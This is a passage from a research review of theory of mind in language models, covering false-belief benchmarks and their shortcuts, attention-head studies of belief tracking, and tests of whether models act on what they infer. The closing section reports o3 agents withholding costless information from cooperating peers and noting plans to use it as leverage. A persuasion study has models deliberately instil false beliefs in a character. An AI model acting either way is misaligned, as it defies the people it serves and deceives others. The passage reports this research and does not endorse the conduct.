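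One of the stories shows what the trace contributes. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes a label on it and then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". Without its reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it reversed its answer, noting that Jake had packed the box himself. De Haan and colleagues conclude, partly from earlier research on mathematics and programming, that reasoning training makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and does not give them a new way of thinking about minds. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, which would require taking many samples from a model without reasoning training and checking whether the right answers appear among them.

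Every model failed when the story placed an object on a container instead of in it. Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and while he is away Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The flower is in plain view, so Adu will see it when he walks in. Claude identified the story as a classic false-belief task in its reasoning and answered that he would go to the chest. The change from "in" to "on" also produced the lowest average score in the study by Nickel and colleagues, and models still failed on it after two more years of development.

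### When the character is right

A model that has learned to expect false beliefs should do badly when the character's belief is true. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) built this check into *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a study of 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used 192 versions of 12 stories. In half of them the character sees the object move, and in half she doesn't. Each passage breaks off just before it names a place ("John looks for the book in the ..."). The researchers then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible next words:

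log odds = log P(old place) − log P(new place)

This number should be above zero when John missed the move and below zero when he saw it. It shifted reliably in the right direction in 14 of the 41 models. The most accurate models, 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, were right 74.5% of the time. The average for all 41 was 56.4%, not far above guessing, while the 613 people who read the same passages were right 82.7% of the time. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The largest models in the main sample had around 32 billion parameters, so the results are better evidence of what a modest amount of training on text can teach than of what the best commercial systems can do.

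Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open models on the same stories and looked separately at true and false beliefs. Larger models did much better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. The wording of each story's last sentence strongly affected the results. The next table gives the share of correct answers for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining.

| Character's belief | Last sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
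|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | "goes to get the book from the ..." | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| false | "thinks the book is in the ..." | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| true | "goes to get the book from the ..." | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| true | "thinks the book is in the ..." | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

On stories with the word "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model was right 94% of the time when the character held a false belief, but only 19% of the time when the character had watched the object move. Someone who tested it only on the false-belief stories might credit it with theory of mind.

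The researchers attribute this to how people use the verb. A speaker who is sure that Bo went to the store will usually say that Alex *knows* Bo went, so "Alex thinks that Bo went" suggests that Alex may be wrong. A model can learn this association from text and then rely on it too much. To test the explanation, Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured how the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model differed between the two wordings, and added the average difference to its middle layers while it read new stories. In stories without the word "thinks", this made the model better at false beliefs and worse at true ones. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effect. Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" also makes human readers more inclined to attribute a false belief, and that the size of this effect falls within the range seen in models. But people responded much more strongly than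 the models did to whether the character had seen the move.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also report that reasoning training made open models worse on true-belief tasks and on false-belief tasks worded without "thinks", which seems to contradict de Haan and colleagues. The difference probably comes from their methods. Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probability of the next word, so the reasoning models could not write out their reasoning first, while de Haan and colleagues let them do so. Reasoning training may help only when the model writes out its reasoning.

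### Shortcuts in the tests

Some tests contain patterns that let a model answer correctly without considering anyone's beliefs. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found one by accident while training models for *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. The test, Hi-ToM, includes nested questions such as where Nathan thinks that Emma thinks that Jack thinks the beans are. The trained model did better on the most deeply nested questions than on the simple ones, and its written reasoning was incoherent. The researchers checked by hand and found a rule that ignores Emma and Jack: name the place where the beans were when Nathan left the room. This rule correctly answers 99% of the most deeply nested questions and 95% of all questions.

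They then audited eight popular tests. For each, they asked a language model to propose shortcuts, wrote every proposal as a simple program, and tested it on unseen questions. A rule counted as a shortcut if it was at least 20 percentage points more accurate than guessing or always giving the most common answer. They also checked whether superficial features, such as the length of an answer option, predicted the right answer. Four of the eight tests had serious shortcuts, which scored over ten points higher than GPT-4o on those tests. Questions about intentions were less vulnerable than questions about where someone believes an object is.

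Training a model on a test with shortcuts harms its performance on other tests. After training on ExploreToM, one of the four tests with shortcuts, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 62% to about 95% on that test, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 44% to about 35%. This happened both when the model learned by imitating correct answers and when it learned by reinforcement learning. Training helped on the four tests without shortcuts, though how much depended on the method. On OpenToM, one of these, the same model scored 46% before training, 83% after imitating correct answers, and 89% after reinforcement learning with written reasoning. The advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation was larger on questions about nested beliefs.

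A model may not use a shortcut even when a test contains one, and Zhong and colleagues consider the flawed tests acceptable for evaluation, the purpose they were designed for. GPT-4o evidently did not use the Hi-ToM rule, or it would have scored higher. But a high score on one of these tests is weak evidence of theory of mind.

Leading language models make few errors about what characters in short stories believe. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested for the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know where an object is to let that knowledge influence their judgement of where someone else will look. GPT-5 assigned almost 100% probability to the place where the character believed the object was and none to its true location. The older GPT-4o was less consistent, assigning the believed location 43% in one condition and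 about 77% in others.

Tracking beliefs is harder in longer conversations. In FANToM, a 2023 test, people join and leave a chat while others share information, and the model has to say what each person believes, who could answer a question and who has a given piece of information. The strictest score gives credit only if the model answers every question about the same piece of information correctly. The best result that year was GPT-4's 12.3 out of 100. A post on the forum LessWrong, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, describes a rerun with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All four scored above 60, with GPT-5.5 at 67.4, compared with 87.5 for the graduate students in the original study.

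The models did well when they chose between two stated beliefs and worse when they listed everyone who knew something. In one chat, Opus 4.8 said Nathaniel knew a story that another speaker had told before Nathaniel arrived. GPT-5.5 tended to make the opposite mistake, leaving people off the list unless they had explicitly confirmed that they knew.

The comparison with people is approximate, because the rerun used a fifth of the questions and marked the answers differently. Some of the official answers are also doubtful. In one conversation, Collin greets Nina as Elena, and Elena had heard about his family's New Year tradition. GPT-5.5 or a competing model answered that Collin thinks Nina knows about the tradition, which is arguably correct but was marked wrong. Zhong and colleagues also found shortcuts in four tests, including FANToM, but shortcuts would tend to raise the models' scores,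 so they cannot explain why the models fall short.

Part of the remaining difficulty may come from following the story rather than from reasoning about minds. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) describes a system that hands story parsing and event tracking over to a formal planning language, which raises scores substantially. A model that loses track of who was in the room will misjudge what they know, even if it understands how seeing leads to believing.

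### A stricter test

All of these tests check whether the answers are right. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the answers come from a theory, meaning a single causal model of how beliefs and desires produce behaviour that can be used both to predict what people will do and to explain what they have done. The theory need not be the one humans have, but it should be coherent (it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically), abstract (it carries over from one kind of situation to another) and consistent (its predictions agree with its explanations).

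To test coherence, the researchers invented a room with a closed box next to a character called Jason and a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each container holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. There are nine possible combinations of beliefs, three of desires and nine of actual contents, so the researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 cases and asked which container Jason would open. They compared its predictions with those of a simple rational model based on beliefs, desires and distance, and with versions that omit some of these. GPT-4o agreed best with the full model. This is a modest success, because the box is the right answer in 85% of cases, but GPT-4o did better than a rule that always picks the box.

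To test for abstractness, the researchers moved the same problem to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, each is an action film, a romance or both, and the character has beliefs about the films and tastes in genre. Every case in the room has an exact counterpart at the festival, so if GPT-4o were applying one theory, its predictions in the room should almost determine its predictions at the festival. The correlation was only 0.48. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the action and asked for the mental state behind it. Its inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well between settings (0.78), but its inferences about desires hardly carried over at all (0.18).

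The researchers tested consistency within one setting at a time. They took GPT-4o's own predictions of what people would do and applied Bayes' rule, as in the example of Ana and the cupboards, to calculate what it should infer from an action. Its actual inferences did not match these calculations well in either setting. The researchers also tried a less strict check. If GPT-4o explains Jason's trip to the basket by saying that he likes oranges, it should predict that trip when told that he likes oranges. It fell short on this check too.

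The failure to carry over to the festival is weaker evidence against a theory of mind than it seems. Fifty steps take little effort, while an hour and a half is a long wait for a film, so a person with a good theory of mind might also make different predictions in the two settings. The researchers expected correlations close to one but did not measure how people would score. The inconsistency between prediction and explanation is harder to excuse, because only the direction of the question changes. However, GPT-4o had to answer at once in a fixed format, without the written reasoning that helped other models with altered stories.

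The researchers tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in November 2024, and no later model seems to have taken the same test. Muchovej and colleagues expect that other models would fail too, but results from other tests give reason to doubt this. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) reports that models released before mid-2025 failed every task in a test where they had to act on what others know, while more recent ones matched humans at modelling other people. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to its opponents in a game. Neither study tests whether a model's predictions and explanations are consistent with each other, so this remains an open question for the strongest models of late 2026.

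### Beliefs in the activations

Some researchers have looked for beliefs in the models' activations. Much of this work concerns attention heads, components in each layer of the network that copy information from some earlier tokens to the current position.

Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave the open model Mistral-7B a story followed by a statement, for example about an object's location. They trained probes on each attention head to predict whether the statement was true according to the protagonist and according to an observer who knew everything. The probes were linear, so they could only draw a straight boundary through the activations and had little capacity to solve the problem themselves. They could predict the observer's belief from many heads and the protagonist's from fewer. Some heads carried enough information to distinguish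 all four combinations of the two beliefs, including the crucial one in which the observer is right and the protagonist is wrong.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar results for a model given video of characters moving around a simple grid. The researchers then pushed the most informative attention heads in a direction set by the boundary their probes had found. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues summarise their work on belief representations in its title, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*.

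So the information is present, at least in models whose internals researchers can inspect. But a successful probe does not show what kind of representation it has detected. A direction that separates "Maxi is wrong" from "Maxi is right" might represent something about minds, or something more general that happens to be true of Maxi.

### A false belief and an outdated photograph

In November 2026 Sahin, Webb and Frankland published the most direct attempt so far to tell these apart, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. They compared false beliefs with out-of-date photographs, as Moran and colleagues had in their study of autistic adults. If a food truck drives from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, a photograph of it on Elm Avenue becomes out of date, and so does Alice's belief that it is there if she didn't see it leave. Only the belief involves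 a mind. Sahin and colleagues added a third case that used Python code instead of a story. The line `b = a.copy()` makes b a separate copy of the list a, so b keeps its old contents when a changes. After `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so b changes too.

They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 1,920 attention heads, and repeated parts of the analysis on Google's Gemma-2-27B. They ran the model on one prompt, saved the output of a single head, and pasted it in while the model processed another prompt. Suppose that in one story the truck moves from Elm to Juniper and Alice misses it, while in the other it moves from Juniper to Elm and she sees it. The right answer is Elm in both, but her belief is out of date only in the first. If a head carries the information "out of date", pasting its output into the second story should push the model towards Juniper, where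 the truck used to be. If the head carries the answer "Elm" instead, pasting its output should make no difference. Other pairs keep the belief out of date and change the answer, or change both.

The researchers gave every head a score for how far it moved the model's preference:

s = [f′(y_causal) − f′(y_target)] − [f(y_causal) − f(y_target)]

Here f(y) is the model's raw score, or logit, for the answer y when it runs normally, and f′(y) is the same score with the head's output pasted in. The correct answer to the second prompt is y_target, and y_causal is the answer expected if the head carries the information in question. A positive s means the head pushed the model in the expected direction.

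Qwen has two largely separate groups of attention heads. One, mainly in layers 29 to 35, tracks whether the belief has diverged from reality. The other, mainly in layers 36 to 46, retrieves the answer. When both the divergence and the answer changed, the sum of each head's two scores closely predicted its effect, with a correlation of 0.98 in Qwen and 0.99 in Gemma.

The same divergence heads appeared in all three kinds of task. Their scores for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with their scores for photographs and at 0.87 with their scores for Python code. To test whether the heads had the same function in each task, the researchers measured how the outputs of 22 of them changed between up-to-date and out-of-date photographs, then added this change while the model processed the text about Alice. This shifted the model's output towards the other location by 23.2 logits more than a random change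 of the same size did. The equivalent change from belief stories gave 20.9, and the one from code gave 15.6. Reversing the direction of the change reversed the effect. Transfer to photograph prompts was weaker, with the change from beliefs having 68% of the effect of the change from photographs, and the change from code having 23%.

A further experiment suggested how the two groups of heads work together. When Alice's belief is false, the later heads attend mainly to the words for the truck's old location. When the researchers removed the out-of-date signal just before those heads, they attended to the current location instead. Adding the signal to stories in which Alice saw the move shifted their attention to the old location. The signal seems to act as a pointer that means roughly "use the old value", and the later heads retrieve that value.

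Other recent work also suggests that models use some of the same machinery for beliefs as for other things. According to its title, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) attributes the difference between belief and fact to how the network routes information. Its companion, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), extends the claim to other situations that language can describe alongside reality.

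These results count against the idea that the models merely memorised Maxi's story, since remembering it would not help with Python. The models may still have something specific to beliefs. Sahin and colleagues searched only for heads that matter in these tasks, used three story templates with two possible answers each, and tested two models of moderate size. They did not try stories with several changes of location, or with one belief nested in another.

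### Whether detecting a mismatch is theory of mind

Brain research gives one reason to think it is not. The right temporoparietal junction, the region whose disruption slightly altered people's moral judgements, responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs, maps or signs. Many neuroscientists take this as evidence that people have dedicated machinery for thinking about minds. The model's heads show no such difference. De Haan and colleagues also cite a rule that a simpler process should not be able to explain success on a test of theory of mind. A mismatch detector is simpler, and it seems to explain much of these two models' success. By that rule, the classic story is a poor test for them, even if it works well for children.

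On the other hand, every theory of mind needs some way to register that a belief is out of date, and there is no obvious reason why this should be separate from the way it registers that a photograph is out of date. People also reuse abilities. For example, a person who uses the same sense of space to follow a friend's directions and to park a car still understands the directions. Albrecht and Stone's broad definition of a model of another agent would certainly cover the mechanism.

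The processing around the detector matters more. Before the heads can signal that Alice's belief is out of date, the model must infer that she couldn't see the truck leave. For a photograph it must infer when the picture was taken, and for a program, what `copy` does. The shared signal comes after these different inferences, and the first of them concerns perception, which photographs don't have. Research by Prakash and colleagues, which Sahin and colleagues discuss, found a signal in language models that depends on whether one character can observe another's actions. This signal is a better candidate for something specific to minds, but models may also be weakest at tracking what characters can see. The alterations they handle worst, transparent bags and flowers on suitcases, change only what the character can see and leave the mismatch problem as it was.

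A theory of mind must also connect beliefs to desires. The photograph will show Elm Avenue whatever happens, but Alice will drive there only if she still wants tacos. The false-belief test doesn't reveal this difference because readers are told what the character wants and only have to predict where she will look. GPT-4o did worst on this part of the test by Muchovej and colleagues, where its inferences about desires in one setting barely predicted those in the other. A mismatch detector is therefore part of a theory of mind but far from all of it.

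Sahin and colleagues propose an experiment that would reveal more about the component. Alice and Bob would each remember a different old location for the truck, so a signal showing only that something is out of date would not be enough. The model would also have to track who believes what.

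## Whether models act on what they infer about others

Someone who notices that her opponent always plays rock will start playing paper. People act on such predictions so reliably that psychologists can test theory of mind by asking questions, and assume that whoever answers well will also act on the answers. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption fails for language models, and introduces the distinction between literal theory of mind (predicting another agent correctly) and functional theory of mind (responding well to that agent).

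### Predicting rock without playing paper

Riemer and colleagues had several older open models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. They separately asked each model to predict the opponent's next move. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The researchers scored the play by its regret, the points a model lost by not giving the best reply:

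Δ = Σ (rₜ* − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the model's reward in round t, and rₜ* is the reward of the best possible policy against the same opponent. A player who wins every round has a regret of 0 per round, and one who picks moves at random has a regret of about 1.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
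| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| A program that counts moves | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 predicted its opponent's next move correctly 97% of the time, yet played only about as well as a random player. Random play is the standard strategy against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but here it made no use of what the model had learned.

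The counting program has no concept of belief or desire, yet it outplayed all the language models. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they define functional theory of mind by how well an agent adapts to others, whatever goes on inside it. Low regret in such a simple game is therefore not evidence of reasoning about minds. Testing for such reasoning requires partners whose behaviour depends on what they have seen or been told.

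The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the mismatch between what a model predicts and how it plays the "knowing-doing gap". Some other papers write "applied" instead of "functional" theory of mind, and use the term more loosely to include predicting and judging what other people do. A model can therefore show applied theory of mind just by answering questions.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

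Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, test applied theory of mind with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story contains no word like "sees" or "thinks" to hint that somebody's beliefs matter. The reader has to realise that nobody can see into a closed can. Three questions follow:

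1. Is Mary likely to be aware that the crisps are mouldy? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the can or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

Each answer depends on the one before it. Mary will pay because she doesn't know about the mould, and paying is reasonable because anyone in her position would do the same. Language models drafted the stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

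| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5, the newest of the 21 models tested, did worse than the older o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 on the second and third questions, so newer models have not always done better on this test. No scores seem to be available for the stronger models released since GPT-5.

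A score of 15% is too low to come from guessing. GPT-4o nearly always called Mary's purchase unreasonable, as though she had known about the mould. The prompt mentions the mould, and the model seems to use that information when judging Mary. It made a similar error with a story in which Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, when the sensible prediction is that he would offer to help her carry it. Even when told to think step by step, it wrote at length about the danger and assumed that the neighbour knew or suspected there was a snake.

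This is the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 seemed almost free of it when asked where a character would look for an object. Familiarity with the classic tests may explain the difference. Three of the large models judged behaviour somewhat better in stories about misleading containers, which resemble those tests, but their scores were still low.

The word "reasonable" is slightly ambiguous, since buying mouldy food could be called unreasonable whatever the buyer knows, but Gu and colleagues found that people answered the three questions more consistently than the models did. A model that says Mary didn't know and still condemns her gives her ignorance no weight, much as a harsh judge gives no weight to the ignorance of Grace, who served poison believing it was sugar.

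### Missing capacity or unused capacity

The models may be unable to work out how an ignorant person will behave, or they may be able to but do so only when prompted. Gu and colleagues tried to close the gap by including the question about Mary's awareness and the model's own answer in the prompt before asking what she would do. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67% to 97% on predicting behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. GPT-4o's rose from 50% to 83% on behaviour, but only from 15% to 42% on judgement. A general instruction to consider everybody's mental state had almost no effect. Combining the reminder with step-by-step reasoning worked best, and brought GPT-4o's accuracy on judgement to 94.7%, according to *Applying theory of mind*, a post by Ai2, the institute that led the project.

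In October 2026 Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, set out the two explanations as rival hypotheses and tested them on three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B gave the sharpest result. On the SimpleToM stories it recognised what people knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. With the reminder, the second figure rose to 63.2%. (Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, so the exact size of the gap depends on how researchers pose and score the questions.)

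The reminder contains only what the model could have inferred by itself. Llama can infer Mary's ignorance from the story, and with the reminder it often predicts her behaviour from her ignorance. But it fails to make both inferences without help, which suggests that it has the ability but doesn't use it. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) gives a compatible account of theory of mind, in which an agent must first decide whether a situation calls for reasoning about minds, and how deeply, and then make the right inference. Most tests remove the need for that decision by asking about a belief, and the reminder removes it too.

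But 63.2% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Without the reminder, Llama scored well below chance because it kept predicting as if everyone knew the hidden fact. The reminder removed most of that bias, but Llama still made many other errors. Saxena and colleagues also warn that such an improvement does not prove the model already had all the necessary knowledge.

Their other results give less support to the idea that the model has a capacity it doesn't use. When they showed Llama a solved question from the same kind of story, its accuracy in predicting behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had prompted the model to reason from what the person knew, both scores should have risen. It may instead have taught the model something about which answers to expect. Briefly training a small set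 of added parameters on the solved question raised accuracy in predicting behaviour to only 37.1%, or to 69.7% when combined with the reminder.

Saxena and colleagues also used DynToM, a test of how a character's beliefs, emotions and intentions change over a series of scenes. In one condition they gave the models a table of the correct mental states. On questions with seven or eight options, Qwen-2.5-7B still answered only 42.2% correctly, Llama 22.0% and GPT-oss-20B 14.5%. The models could not use the information in the table, at least with that prompt, so small models probably do lack some capacity, especially for problems with several steps. The large effect of reminders on Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that the problem for bigger models is more a failure to use the abilities they have.

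An agent that can infer what others know but doesn't act on it can be as bad for the people who rely on it as an agent that can't, since nobody will be there to remind it that, for example, a neighbour hasn't seen a snake. The failure to act is easier to fix, though, because a developer could program the harness to prompt the model, before each action, to consider who is affected and what they know.

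### Acting when nobody knows everything

Answering a question about Mary is quite different from acting on a belief. In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026), models control agents in a simulated house. Each agent receives some private facts, such as which cabinet is the right one. It can enter only certain rooms and send only a few messages, sometimes only to certain partners. The agents succeed if the objects end up where the task requires.

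The researchers describe what the agents must know with an operator, K. Suppose agent A puts a bowl on a table and agent B, in another room, has to confirm it. Write φ for "the bowl is on the table". Then

K_B(φ)

means that B knows the bowl is there, which in this test requires that B has seen it or that someone has told B. If a third agent, C, must check that B knows, the goal becomes

K_C(K_B(φ))

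C can fail at this even when the bowl is on the table and B knows it, because nobody told C that B had received the message. The tasks nest up to three of these operators. At the end of each run, the researchers also turn the operators into questions, such as what state one agent thinks the fridge is in, so they can compare how well a model acts with how well it answers questions about the same situation.

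An agent might fail a task because it cannot find its way around the house. To rule this out, the researchers first ran every task with all private facts shared among the agents, and discarded any task the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the tasks were physically unsolvable. In the real test, the agents had twice as many turns and messages as the trial run had used. Each model attempted each task three times, and the main score counts a task only if all three attempts succeeded, because one success in three could be luck.

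The table gives results for the standard and hard task sets. "Acts" is the average share of runs in which the agents completed the task, and "answers" is the average share in which they passed the questions about one another's knowledge.

| Model | Standard: acts | Standard: answers | Standard: acts, three in three | Hard: acts | Hard: answers | Hard: acts, three in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
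| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 22.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 44.2% | 0% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 0% | 5.0% | 52.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 0% | 5.8% | 44.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 31.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 8.3% | 36.7% | 0% |

All seven models scored zero on the hard set, although they answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. The researchers were looking for tasks that current models cannot do, so the zero is less dramatic than it sounds. A coding agent wrote the tasks from examples, and 90% of the examples for the hard set (80% for the standard set) were tasks that models such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had already failed. The score also required a model to succeed in all three runs, which a model that succeeds in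 one run out of twenty will almost never do. The single-run averages of 3% to 8% are therefore more informative.

On the standard set, both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering questions, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. Every model answered more questions correctly on the hard set than on the standard one, so the questions attached to the hard tasks were probably easier, which exaggerates the gap between answering and acting. The figures are also rough, because they appear to rest on 40 tasks per set, although the paper gives 150, and because the researchers counted missing runs as failures for the last three models in the table.

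The agents' mistakes are better evidence than their scores. Juneja and colleagues read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent opened a fridge as required but never told the partners who needed to know. In another, the only agent that knew the right table first messaged someone it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to the partner it could. Some agents kept asking a partner to do something in a room the partner couldn't enter. Part of the problem may be keeping track of beliefs, since *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* found that even GPT-5.5 does this less consistently than people in long conversations. But these agents often had the fact they needed and failed to work out what it meant for another agent.

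Failures are harder to attribute to poor theory of mind outside a purpose-built test. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) reviewed 242 failures in multi-agent software that earlier annotators had attributed to misalignment between the agents. They could cleanly trace only 39 of these to an agent's failure to account for what another agent knew, wanted or was supposed to do. Many of the others involved no such mistake or had another possible cause, such as a setting in the software that controlled the agents.

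### Planning what someone else will believe

A model that struggles to keep its partners informed might struggle even more to shape what they believe. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) tested this by reversing the false-belief test. The model had to give a character a specified belief without talking to her. For example, to make Olivia think that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby, the model can bring her into the kitchen while the machine is there, send her away, and then move the machine to the lobby. Harder tasks involve several goals at once, or beliefs about beliefs.

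For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the same beliefs arise and asked the model questions about it. The model passed the story version only if it answered every question correctly. The next table covers the 440 tasks that involve a false belief.

| Model | Produced the beliefs by acting | Answered the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 350 (80%) | 338 (77%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 209 (48%) | 355 (81%) |
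| Claude Opus 4.1 | 160 (36%) | 356 (81%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 148 (34%) | 370 (84%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 (0.2%) | 44 (10%) |

Three strong models from 2025 were much better at answering questions than at acting, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both. It completed 74 tasks despite getting their questions wrong, so it did not need to answer correctly to act correctly. The researchers also recruited 40 people online, who had to pass two simple tasks to take part. GPT-5 was the only model to outperform them, though its results varied more than theirs between settings such as a hotel and a military base.

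Yet the same GPT-5 predicted behaviour correctly in only 64% of the SimpleToM stories, even though a child could follow them. One likely reason is that nothing in the story about Mary draws attention to what she knows. Slater and colleagues, by contrast, told the models exactly which beliefs to produce, so GPT-5 did not have to notice that beliefs mattered. If so, the model fails at the step Wagner and colleagues put first, deciding to consider other minds at all.

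A competitive game also makes it obvious that other minds matter. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises in which Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini predicted each opponent's next move on an escalation scale where strategic nuclear war scores 1,000. In open-ended games, Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Claude exploited the patterns it found in its opponents' behaviour, and GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression.

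Much smaller models seem to lack the ability altogether. In the test in *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026), one agent knows which of two boxes contains money and must guide or mislead another through its movements, gaze, facial expressions and speech. Eleven models that process both images and text, all with fewer than 15 billion parameters, failed to do this reliably. Most could not even move and look consistently towards one of the boxes. A hybrid system with a purpose-built theory-of-mind component succeeded in every condition.

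Slater and colleagues find it encouraging that every model, like the human participants, was better at producing true beliefs than false ones. This is weak reassurance, because a false belief takes more work to produce. The agent has to hide some events from Olivia as well as show her others. The difference was also much smaller for GPT-5 than for most other models. Finally, the experiment measured only what models can do when told to, and gave them no reason to want Olivia to be wrong.

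### Withholding help that costs nothing

Agents can also fail to help one another when helping doesn't require them to infer what others are thinking. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (April 2026), Yadav, Black and Sourbut set up groups of ten agents, all running on the same model, for 20 rounds of work. Each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory showed which agent had each piece. Asking and sharing were free, and an agent that shared a piece kept its own copy. All the agents had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue, although each agent's own revenue came only from the tasks it submitted itself.

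The best policy for an agent is to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit finished tasks at once. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks on average. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, and the weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many. General ability did not predict performance across the eight models, though eight is too few to rule out a connection.

To find out why the agents fell short, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software made all the requests, and the model only had to decide whether to share. In another, software granted every request, and the model only had to ask and submit.

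| Model | Model does everything | Software asks, model shares | Software shares, model asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Measured against the simple program, GPT-4.1 mini was bad at both sharing information and using it. The o3 model did nearly perfect work when other agents' information arrived automatically, but when the others needed o3 to share its own information, the group achieved almost nothing.

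The private notes that agents wrote before each move support the same conclusion. Explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage appeared in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the environment had no market and bargaining could only slow the group down. Such notes may be rationalisations of o3's choices rather than their causes, but they show that o3 had represented what the other agents lacked and had done so in order to exploit it.

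The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to share is weaker. When o3-mini agents made their own requests, they shared truthfully about 95 times for every 100 requests, and the group did three times as well as when software made the requests automatically. A model that was simply unwilling to share would not behave like this. The large number of automatic requests may have confused it or made it distrust the other agents.

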